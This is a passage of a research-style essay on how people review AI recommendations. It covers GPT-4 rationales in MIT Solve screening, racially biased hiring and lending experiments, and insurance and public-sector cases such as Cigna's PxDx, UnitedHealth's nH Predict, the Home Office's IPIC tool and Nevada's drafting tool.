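The agreement figures in Okoone's account match those from 2024, which suggests that the researchers reanalysed the same decisions against a different benchmark. If so, the conclusion about rationales depends on how expert opinion is turned into a benchmark. An average rating reflects how good an application is, whereas a pass-or-reject verdict treats a borderline application like an outstanding one. Finding that one condition improved on no AI and the other did not is also weaker evidence of a difference between them than a direct comparison. In each version, rationales made people more likely to follow some rejections but did not improve quality over the bare recommendation. Whether rationales cancel the benefit of having AI is much less certain.

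### Productive overrides

The 2026 version defines a *productive override* as a decision in which a person recognises a wrong recommendation and does not follow it. According to that version, as Wright quotes it, rationales suppress such overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The mouse-tracking data in the 2024 paper give this claim only limited support. Lane and Boussioux recorded clicks for 1,959 decisions to measure how closely people engaged with an application. They report that when GPT-4 rejected an application on objective grounds and gave its reasons, people who clicked more were more likely to override it.

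Their coefficients do not quite show that. The model is linear and uses the logarithm of clicks, so each coefficient gives the change in the chance of passing an application when a person clicks about 2.7 times as much:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on an objective criterion | −39 points | −22 points | −11 points |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | −10 points | −31 points | −22 points |

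In every group, people who clicked more also rejected more applications. For objective rejections, this tendency was weaker among people who saw the rationale, but that does not mean close engagement led them to override the model.

Lane and Boussioux suggest that, for subjective rejections, people without a rationale searched the application for the reason, while people with one relied on it. This is plausible, but the figure for the rationale group does not differ reliably from either of the others. Clicks are also a crude measure. Screeners who rejected an application had to select the criterion it failed, which may have added clicks. People also chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may have differed in other ways.

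Decision times are a little more informative. Screeners took about as long with rationales as without them, although they had more to read. They must have skimmed the rationales or spent less time on the application.

In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding on, but people did not accept significantly more of the advice. An explanation can therefore draw attention away from checking without visibly changing decisions. The MIT Solve data do not establish that reviewers made the extra rejections because they checked less.

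### Why rejections and passes differed

According to Okoone, the researchers attribute the asymmetry partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting an application also feels safer because it commits no money. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* notes that people still followed some wrong recommendations to pass an application.

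The asymmetry could have a simpler cause. Without AI, people already passed 78% of the applications that GPT-4 passed but rejected only 24% of those it rejected on subjective grounds, so rationales for rejection had many more decisions to change. Lane and Boussioux did not include a set of applications that GPT-4 would pass and most people would reject, so we can't tell whether rationales are more persuasive when they support rejection or when they contradict what the reader already thinks.

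GPT-4 disagreed with people so often partly because the researchers had made it strict. With a lenient model, rationales might mainly help weak applications pass.

It is also unclear who was right in these disagreements. Nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded, so the screeners' decisions can only be compared with the experts' opinions, and four other experts might have judged some applications differently. Unassisted screeners passed 68% of the applications, although the organisers wanted to screen out more than half. In interviews, screeners said that people tend to give an application the benefit of the doubt. MIT Solve may therefore have wanted some of the rejections that the rationales encouraged.

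GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it might influence reviewers at least as much. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a real trial with the same result as the invented one about data analysts. The 50 practitioners in the real trial followed an AI agent's randomly assigned lean on 86% of their analytical decisions.

### The cost of a wrong rejection

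How much the extra rejections matter depends on how many are wrong and how bad a wrong one is. Suppose a share *w* of GPT-4's subjective rejections are wrong, and a rationale makes screeners 11.5 points more likely to follow right and wrong ones alike. For every 100 such recommendations, the rationale then causes 11.5*w* wrong rejections and prevents 11.5(1 − *w*) wrong passes. If a wrong rejection is *k* times as harmful as a wrong pass, the rationale does net harm when

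*w* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half of the rejections would have to be wrong. If a wrong rejection is four times as harmful as the other error, only more than a fifth of them would have to be wrong.

For MIT Solve, *k* is probably well above one. A weak application that passes takes the judges some time to read, but they can still turn it down. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes wrongly passing an application as the safer kind of error. The article covers a screening tool that MIT Solve later put into use, which passes or rejects the clearer cases and leaves the rest to staff. In an audit of 80 of the tool's decisions, staff agreed with 70. Of the ten disputed applications, the tool had passed eight and rejected two, and on a second reading staff decided that one of the rejections was right. That leaves one wrong rejection, but the article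 does not give the total number of rejections among the 80, so an error rate can't be calculated.

The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. In 53% of the applications that both the tool and staff rejected, staff found at least one of the tool's stated reasons wrong. A faulty reason is therefore weak evidence that a rejection is wrong. A screener who overrode every rejection with a faulty reason would let through about half of the applications the tool had rightly rejected.

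A second reader gives some protection. MIT Solve normally has two screeners judge each application separately and discuss it if they disagree. If they decided independently, at the rates found for subjective rejections, both would reject the application 6% of the time without AI, 19% of the time with the bare recommendation and 31% of the time with the rationale. Reading the same rationale could make their decisions more alike, which would raise the last figure.

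De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, advise companies to withhold AI rationales when they screen ideas. That seems sensible for a fast first round in which rejection is final, but one contest can't support it as a general rule. Okoone reports that the researchers behind the 2026 version suggest rationales could be useful in fraud detection or compliance checks, where an organisation may prefer caution. Whether that counts as caution depends on whose losses one considers, since an insurer that refuses an honest claim as fraudulent saves money by leaving the claimant unpaid.

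Wrong rejections are also harder to discover. Several more people read an application that passes and can notice that it is weak, but the judges never see one that MIT Solve rejects. Similarly, later reviewers never see a job application that an employer discards in the first round. To find these mistakes, an organisation has to give a random sample of its rejected applications to people who have seen neither the recommendation nor the rationale.

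## Simulated hiring and lending decisions

MIT Solve opened its real applications to an experiment, which employers rarely do. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Aylin Caliskan calls access to real hiring data "almost impossible". Researchers therefore mostly simulate decisions about jobs and loans. Simulation lets them set how biased the recommendations are and measure how much of that bias carries over into people's choices.

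As with borderline benefit claims, a choice between two equally good candidates has no wrong answer, so bias shows up only across many decisions.

### Shortlists with a racial bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to shortlist job candidates. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similarly good work histories. Names and memberships of student or heritage groups signalled race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which disguised the purpose of the study and helped identify participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

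The 16 occupations included eight well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. Each participant made one shortlist without AI, then three more with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. Neutral recommendations included one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. To set the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues had three real language models match résumés to job descriptions, and copied the rates at which the models favoured white candidates. They also tested each bias in reverse, favouring non-white candidates.

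The analysis covered 1,526 shortlists, leaving out those that included the unqualified candidate and others affected by a mistake in the recommendation rates. The table gives the percentage of these that favoured white candidates. The AI's figures are averages over the three racial comparisons, and the participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
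|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ detectably from the AI's. Participants also followed most of the severe bias, even though it was fairly obvious. This qualifies Kyra Wilson's statement to the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. Reversing the direction of a severe bias changed the result by 81 percentage points for well-paid jobs and 71 for low-paid ones, similar to the randomly leaning agent's effect on data practitioners.

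Little weakened people's tendency to follow a biased AI. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as competence. The University of Washington reports that this reduced bias by 13%. But in the paper, people who took the test first favoured Black and Hispanic candidates about 13 points more often for well-paid jobs and Asian candidates about 13 points less often for low-paid jobs. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test's effect also depended on the type of job, not on the AI's recommendations, so it is poor evidence that people followed a biased AI less.

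Participants with a low opinion of the AI resisted its bias only in some cases. Some said afterwards that its recommendations had not been important to them. A severe bias that matched common stereotypes, recommending white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for low-paid ones, changed these participants' choices by only 4 points on average, but one that ran against the stereotypes changed them by 49. Perhaps they resisted only the kind of bias they expected. This exploratory analysis found no sign that hiring experience helped.

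Participants saw a green tick or a red cross for each candidate. The instructions said that information about the AI's reasons might also appear, but Wilson and colleagues did not compare recommendations with and without reasons. Their experiment suggests that reviewers can pick up an AI's bias without a persuasive rationale, but it doesn't show whether a rationale would increase or reduce that bias. With severe bias, a rationale could have added at most 10 to 15 points. It might also have reduced the bias if the reason for preferring one of two equal candidates looked silly.

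### Professionals warned about discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024) tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. The experiment, conducted for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had three stages.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out those first two. The generic models strongly favoured men and slightly favoured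 Germans.

In the last stage, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of them had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and explained it with plus and minus signs for each characteristic. A professional using the generic AI could see two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female". The researchers also warned these professionals that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

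Despite the warning, they followed the generic AI no less than others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead of favouring them, and Italians also lost out.

Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If people who ignore the AI pick either applicant equally often, only about 10% of the professionals followed it. This helps explain why the Commission's summaries sound so different. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair. Both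 can be true, because a weak influence in the same direction across thousands of choices can reverse a small preference.

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either version of the AI every time, but they earned no more with AI than without it. So they underrelied on its predictions but still picked up some of its bias.

Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the AI much more closely than the professionals in the European experiment did. The most likely reason is that Wilson's four candidates were equally qualified, so the recommendation served as a tie-breaker. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing. If this is right, an AI's bias affects people's decisions most when the choice is close. But the experiments differed in many other ways,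 including the participants' expertise and pay.

The researchers also held interviews and small workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests above their own view of what was fair. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. They also believed they were better than an AI at judging "soft" qualities. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 professionals, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may notice discrimination and still not consider it their job to stop it.

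### Declining to look

Reviewers may also avoid information. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), first circulated in 2025 as "Preference for Explanations", online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that there were 2,512 of them. Participants reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted a real $10,000 loan. An AI rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could fund only the borrower the AI rated less likely to default, or override the AI and fund both.

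In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants could view the AI's prediction before deciding and, in many conditions, an explanation of it. About 80% chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

Chan also varied how participants were paid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that one group received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and another received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group looked at the prediction more often, but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was clearest when the explanation was described as a check on sensitive characteristics such as race and gender, and almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. These participants seem to have avoided the explanation because it could make a profitable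 decision uncomfortable, not simply to save themselves some reading.

When explanations revealed that race and gender had contributed to a borrower's high-risk rating, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards funding both borrowers. Altiorem also gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Roughly three quarters of the people who learned of the bias still did not move in that direction.

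When other participants could penalise people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation, they took away 13.3% of these people's earnings. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

A second experiment found that people also undervalue explanations when fairness isn't at stake. An AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that the rating was too harsh if the AI had based it on the gap. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when the researchers explained the logic to them.

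A caseworker who knows why a claimant missed an appointment could make the same mistake. The caseworker can use that knowledge to spot a bad recommendation only if they also find out that the model counted the missed appointment against the claimant.

### Reading the explanation and being swayed

Bias goes uncorrected when people avoid an explanation that contains evidence of it, and also when they read the explanation and become more willing to accept the recommendation. Requiring people to read explanations would address the first problem, but it would also expose more of them to persuasion.

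Requiring reviewers to read explanations might only slightly increase how often they override biased recommendations, even when the explanations are honest. Suppose reviewers see 100 biased lending recommendations and override 26% of them after reading an explanation that reveals the bias, but 18% otherwise. They would override about 22 recommendations if 45% of reviewers read the explanation, and 26 if everyone did. A rationale that never mentions race does not alert reviewers to racial bias, however many of them read it.

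Few experiments have tested model-written rationales in hiring or lending, and none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have involved working recruiters or loan officers. The closest is *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 306 lay people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answers. One group saw only the prediction. A second could also explore explanations on a dashboard of charts and short texts, and a third could explore them through a scripted chatbot. In another group, GPT-4 answered questions and turned the same kinds of explanation into prose.

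The AI was right 70% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, its accuracy and the published averages for agreement and accuracy are enough to work out both acceptance rates:

wrong-acceptance rate = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| What participants had | Agreement with AI | Accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74% | 62% | 76% | 70% |
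| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 63% | 87% | 93% |

With GPT-4's explanations, people accepted about 11 percentage points more of the right predictions and 23 points more of the wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, those who saw GPT-4's explanations kept their answer 11% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the prediction and 29% for those with the dashboard.

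Haste doesn't explain this, since the GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the group that saw only the prediction. The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts had influenced the AI. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. However, most of the rise in agreement also occurred with the dashboard, so GPT-4's prose can't be its main cause. Each person saw only about three wrong predictions, and the GPT-4 group was added later to the preregistered study.

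Other lending experiments test different kinds of explanation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study, found that people accepted 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with one based on the applicant's characteristics, and 70.9% with one that showed predicted outcomes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested explanations based on similar past applicants, rules, and changes that would reverse the decision, but no model-written prose. Although experiments on such prose are missing, developers are already working on ways to generate it. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a method for training language models to write narrative explanations, with mortgage approval as a test case.

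A field experiment with real loan evaluators had a better result. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an Arizona State University interview with the researcher Tian Lu, describes how the experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw the signals did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more accurate. They could spot cases where the signals seemed to contradict one another, and in those cases the algorithm was often wrong. Evaluators working with the algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. Lu gives no figures, and warns that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

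Evaluators in Lu's study saw signals that could conflict, and those conflicts helped them. A language model asked to justify a rejection may write a paragraph without such conflicts, which would deprive reviewers of that clue. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it would explain why explanations helped in one lending study and not in the other.

Professionals may also contribute information that the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed small-business loans and found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information. This supports the European volunteers' confidence in their own judgement of soft qualities, at least for profit, but doesn't show that they would notice bias.

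### A true reason for a biased ranking

In an invented example, a model ranks applicants for account manager jobs, recommends whom to interview and writes a rationale for each rejection. One reads, "Strong academic record, but limited client-facing experience compared with other applicants." The recruiter opens the résumé, finds eight months in a client-facing job, and accepts the rejection.

The reason is true, and it is relevant to the job. But suppose 60 white and 60 Black applicants have less than a year of client-facing experience and are otherwise equally qualified. The model treats them like this:

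| Applicants with under a year of client-facing experience | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for "limited client-facing experience" | 20 | 40 |
| Recommended for interview, citing "transferable skills" | 40 | 20 |

A recruiter who checks all 60 rejections against the résumés will find every stated reason correct. The bias lies in how often the model overlooks the same weakness in other applicants, as with the debt ratio in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that an explanation can be correct without being the only possible one, and warns that organisations may use explanations to avoid liability.

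"Limited" is also a subjective judgement, and rationales made MIT Solve's screeners more willing to reject on subjective grounds. The recruiter has no obvious reason to object, because eight months is not very long.

To find the bias, the recruiter would have to look at the applicants the model recommended as well as those it rejected. The first step is to take everyone with under a year of client-facing experience, whatever the model wrote about them, and compare rejection rates by race, which here are 33% for white applicants and 67% for Black applicants. If the recruiter looked only at rejections, they would see that 40 of the 60 rejected applicants were Black, which could mean that more Black applicants lacked experience.

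The recruiter should also check whether the job requires a year of such experience, and whether the employer set that requirement before seeing the applicants. If the job does require it, the 60 interview recommendations need explaining as much as the 60 rejections. The model may give different reasons for different groups, so the comparison has to include all similarly qualified applicants, not only those whose rationales contain the same phrase.

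Another check is to rerun the model on the same résumé with a different name. The recruiter would also have to change other signs of race, such as membership of a student association, and repeat the test on many résumés, since a model's answers can vary between runs. If the recommendation keeps changing with the applicant's apparent race, experience can't be the whole explanation.

One recruiter may not have enough files to see the pattern. With only six applicants in each group, the same rates would mean two rejections against four. If the model rejected six of the 12 at random, a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time. The employer could combine all its recruiters' records, but it would need to know or estimate the applicants' race and to have kept the files of rejected applicants.

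## Records from insurance claims and public administration

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence about reviewers comes from leaked documents, court filings and freedom-of-information requests. These sources are slanted because journalists and plaintiffs look for the worst cases, while companies and ministries tend to describe how a procedure is supposed to work.

The systems with the fullest records also predate the use of language models for this work:

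| System | What it gives the reviewer | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx, at the American insurer Cigna | A flag that a test does not match the diagnosis | A doctor signs the denial |
| nH Predict, at the American insurer UnitedHealth | A forecast of how long a patient will need nursing care | A coordinator approves more care or refers the case to a doctor, who can deny it |
| IPIC, at the UK Home Office | A recommended next step in an immigration case | An official accepts or rejects it |
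| A drafting tool at Nevada's unemployment agency | A draft ruling with reasons | A referee edits or approves it |

Only the Nevada tool writes prose, so the other cases can't show what a rationale would add. They can show how review suffers when there are too many files or when overriding takes more work than accepting.

### Batch denials at Cigna

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. When a claim doesn't match the list, Cigna's software marks it for denial and one of the company's doctors approves the denial. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade ago.

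In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors had used a claim-review system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

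At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. The benefits caseworker needs ten minutes to read the doctor's letter. If Cigna's doctors had spent that long on each file, the company would have needed more than 140 of them working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

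The savings seem to have depended on denying claims without a real review. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. A real review would therefore have cost more than it saved. Cigna, which had until then paid for the test, added it to the list.

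This is purely perfunctory review, since a doctor who doesn't open the file can't notice that a denial is wrong. The problem went beyond individual doctors. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled, and one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Automation bias is a poor description of what happened, because the doctors had no other evidence in front of them to weigh against the machine's advice.

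The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said that the list only identified claims that Cigna had a right to reject, and a simple matching rule could be accurate. One wrong denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was how he would have documented one. The second doctor's review was slower and gave a reason, but it repeated the mistake. An outside reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test.

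Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so a denial only affected who paid. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica could not establish how many claims that passed through the system were approved.

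Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to claim the denied benefits. After a Cigna doctor submitted an affidavit, the judge also accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The finding on standing illustrates how hard it is for patients to find out what part a machine played in their case.

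By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to its *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) with the two remaining plaintiffs. Its witnesses were giving evidence for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The plaintiffs were to ask at the end of October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and an earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. As of August 2026, no court had decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

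### Predicted stays at UnitedHealth

The UnitedHealth case concerns older patients who need skilled nursing after leaving hospital. They belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, manages this care with nH Predict, a tool that compares each patient with past ones.

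UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists judging by their job description, work with patients and facilities. The coordinators can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, who decides from the patient's records without relying on the tool.

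The plaintiffs, by contrast, allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that nH Predict in effect decides when payment stops. They also allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that Lokken was 91, and that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before his family began paying for nearly a year of care.

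UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the allegations about the target and the discipline. If there was such a target, much of its effect would depend on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average stay. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave coordinators almost no discretion. A target for the average stay would let one patient stay longer than predicted, but only if another left sooner.

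Even by UnitedHealth's account, the forecast could affect denials without any doctor seeing it. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, and each review is another opportunity to stop payment. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, a patient with four reviews would face a risk of about 19%. Checking only how doctors decide the cases sent to them would miss this effect.

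A United States Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's rate of denying care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth also handed review of these cases to naviHealth on the same date. A new contractor with stricter doctors could have raised the denial rate even without an algorithm.

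The suit may eventually produce better evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, how the company oversees it, and how the company evaluates and disciplines the staff who use it, but not the source code. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The surviving breach of contract claims depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions.

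In August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Potter notes that Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

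### Unequal effort at the Home Office

The Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to the Home Office's records and recommends which case an official should work on next and what action to consider. The fullest official description is in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information regulator, on a request for documents about the tool.

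The Home Office told the regulator that officials can accept or reject each recommendation, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. After accepting a recommendation, an official still has to enter the action in another system to carry it out. The Home Office also said that IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff check a random sample of data or rules every year. The regulator accepted this account and allowed the Home Office to keep parts of the user guides secret.

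The material that the Home Office did release shows that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the training materials require officials to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The campaign group Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. It argues that officials facing heavy targets and backlogs will be tempted to accept whatever is recommended. The Home Office denied having targets for acceptances and rejections, but its denial did not cover targets for the number of cases, so both accounts could be true.

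Requiring caseworkers to explain overrides also makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, catching an error was worth 60 minutes to the caseworker, and the expected benefit of a check was 4.8 minutes. If each override also takes 15 minutes to explain, catching an error is worth only 45 minutes and the expected benefit falls to 3.6 minutes, so a four-minute check is no longer worth doing.

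Asking officials to explain why they reject a recommendation can reveal faults in the rules and make it harder for them to reject recommendations on a whim. The problem is asking for explanations only when they reject one. Privacy International published a statement on behalf of people whose cases involved IPIC, complaining that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons, including in cases of people in immigration detention. Nobody reading such a file later could tell whether the official had thought about the recommendation.

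No public figures seem to exist for how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations, how long they take or how many of the recommendations are wrong. The evidence is about how the screen and the rules are designed. It gives good reason to expect overreliance but doesn't measure it.

An office could require officials to give a reason for every decision, including decisions to accept a recommendation. This would make officials using IPIC write something, but it might not work with a language model, because the model has already written the reason for accepting. The official could leave that rationale in place and write only when overriding it. The file would then contain three good paragraphs supporting a decision that nobody had examined, and it would look better than an IPIC file with no reasons.

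### When the machine writes the draft

In Nevada, people who are refused unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee. The technology site Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that the state's employment department planned to have a Google language model read the transcripts and documents from these hearings and draft the rulings. Officials said a referee would review every draft before the department issued a ruling. They expected the tool to cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases.

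A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, objected that the time savings would come only if the review was cursory. That is a little too strong, because a model could save typing time without replacing any thought if the referee has just heard the case and already knows what to decide. But referees often work out the decision while writing it. When they try to write down why they believe the employer rather than the worker, they may discover that they can't, like the people in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments who tried to explain zips, and reading a finished draft doesn't give them that warning.

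Five minutes is also too short to check a draft against a long transcript. A referee who relies on memory may well notice an invented witness but miss that the draft leaves out one answer from the middle of the hearing. Courts that hear further appeals usually defer to the findings of fact made at this stage, so an omission the referee overlooks may be hard to correct.

Nevada's referees have one advantage over the benefits caseworker if they conducted the hearing, because they heard the evidence before seeing the model's draft. They could write down a provisional outcome then, which would make the process a form of commit-first review. Nevada is the public case closest to the subject of fluent rationales, but it has the least data. The state does not appear to have published how often referees change a draft's outcome, or how often higher bodies reverse rulings drafted this way.

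In 2025 the German insurer Allianz described Project Nemo, a system it had introduced in Australia to handle claims of under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Several AI agents each check something different, such as the policy's terms, the weather or signs of fraud. Another agent then summarises their findings for a claims handler, who makes the final decision. Allianz said that the agents took less than five minutes and that the system cut the time to settle a claim by 80%.

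Faster handling helps a household whose frozen food has spoiled, and a small claim for food is a sensible place to start. But the time saved doesn't show whether a handler checks efficiently or accepts every summary, and Allianz's account doesn't include an override rate. The summary also combines the work of several agents, so the handler could take their agreement as confirmation, as participants did in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment.

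### Civil servants who did not defer

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in which people did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert. The experiments took place in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs and received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. These results are a reason not to conclude from the insurance and immigration cases that officials simply defer to machines.

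In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this problem *selective adherence*. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who thought little of the AI showed a similar pattern, resisting its bias mainly when it went against stereotypes.

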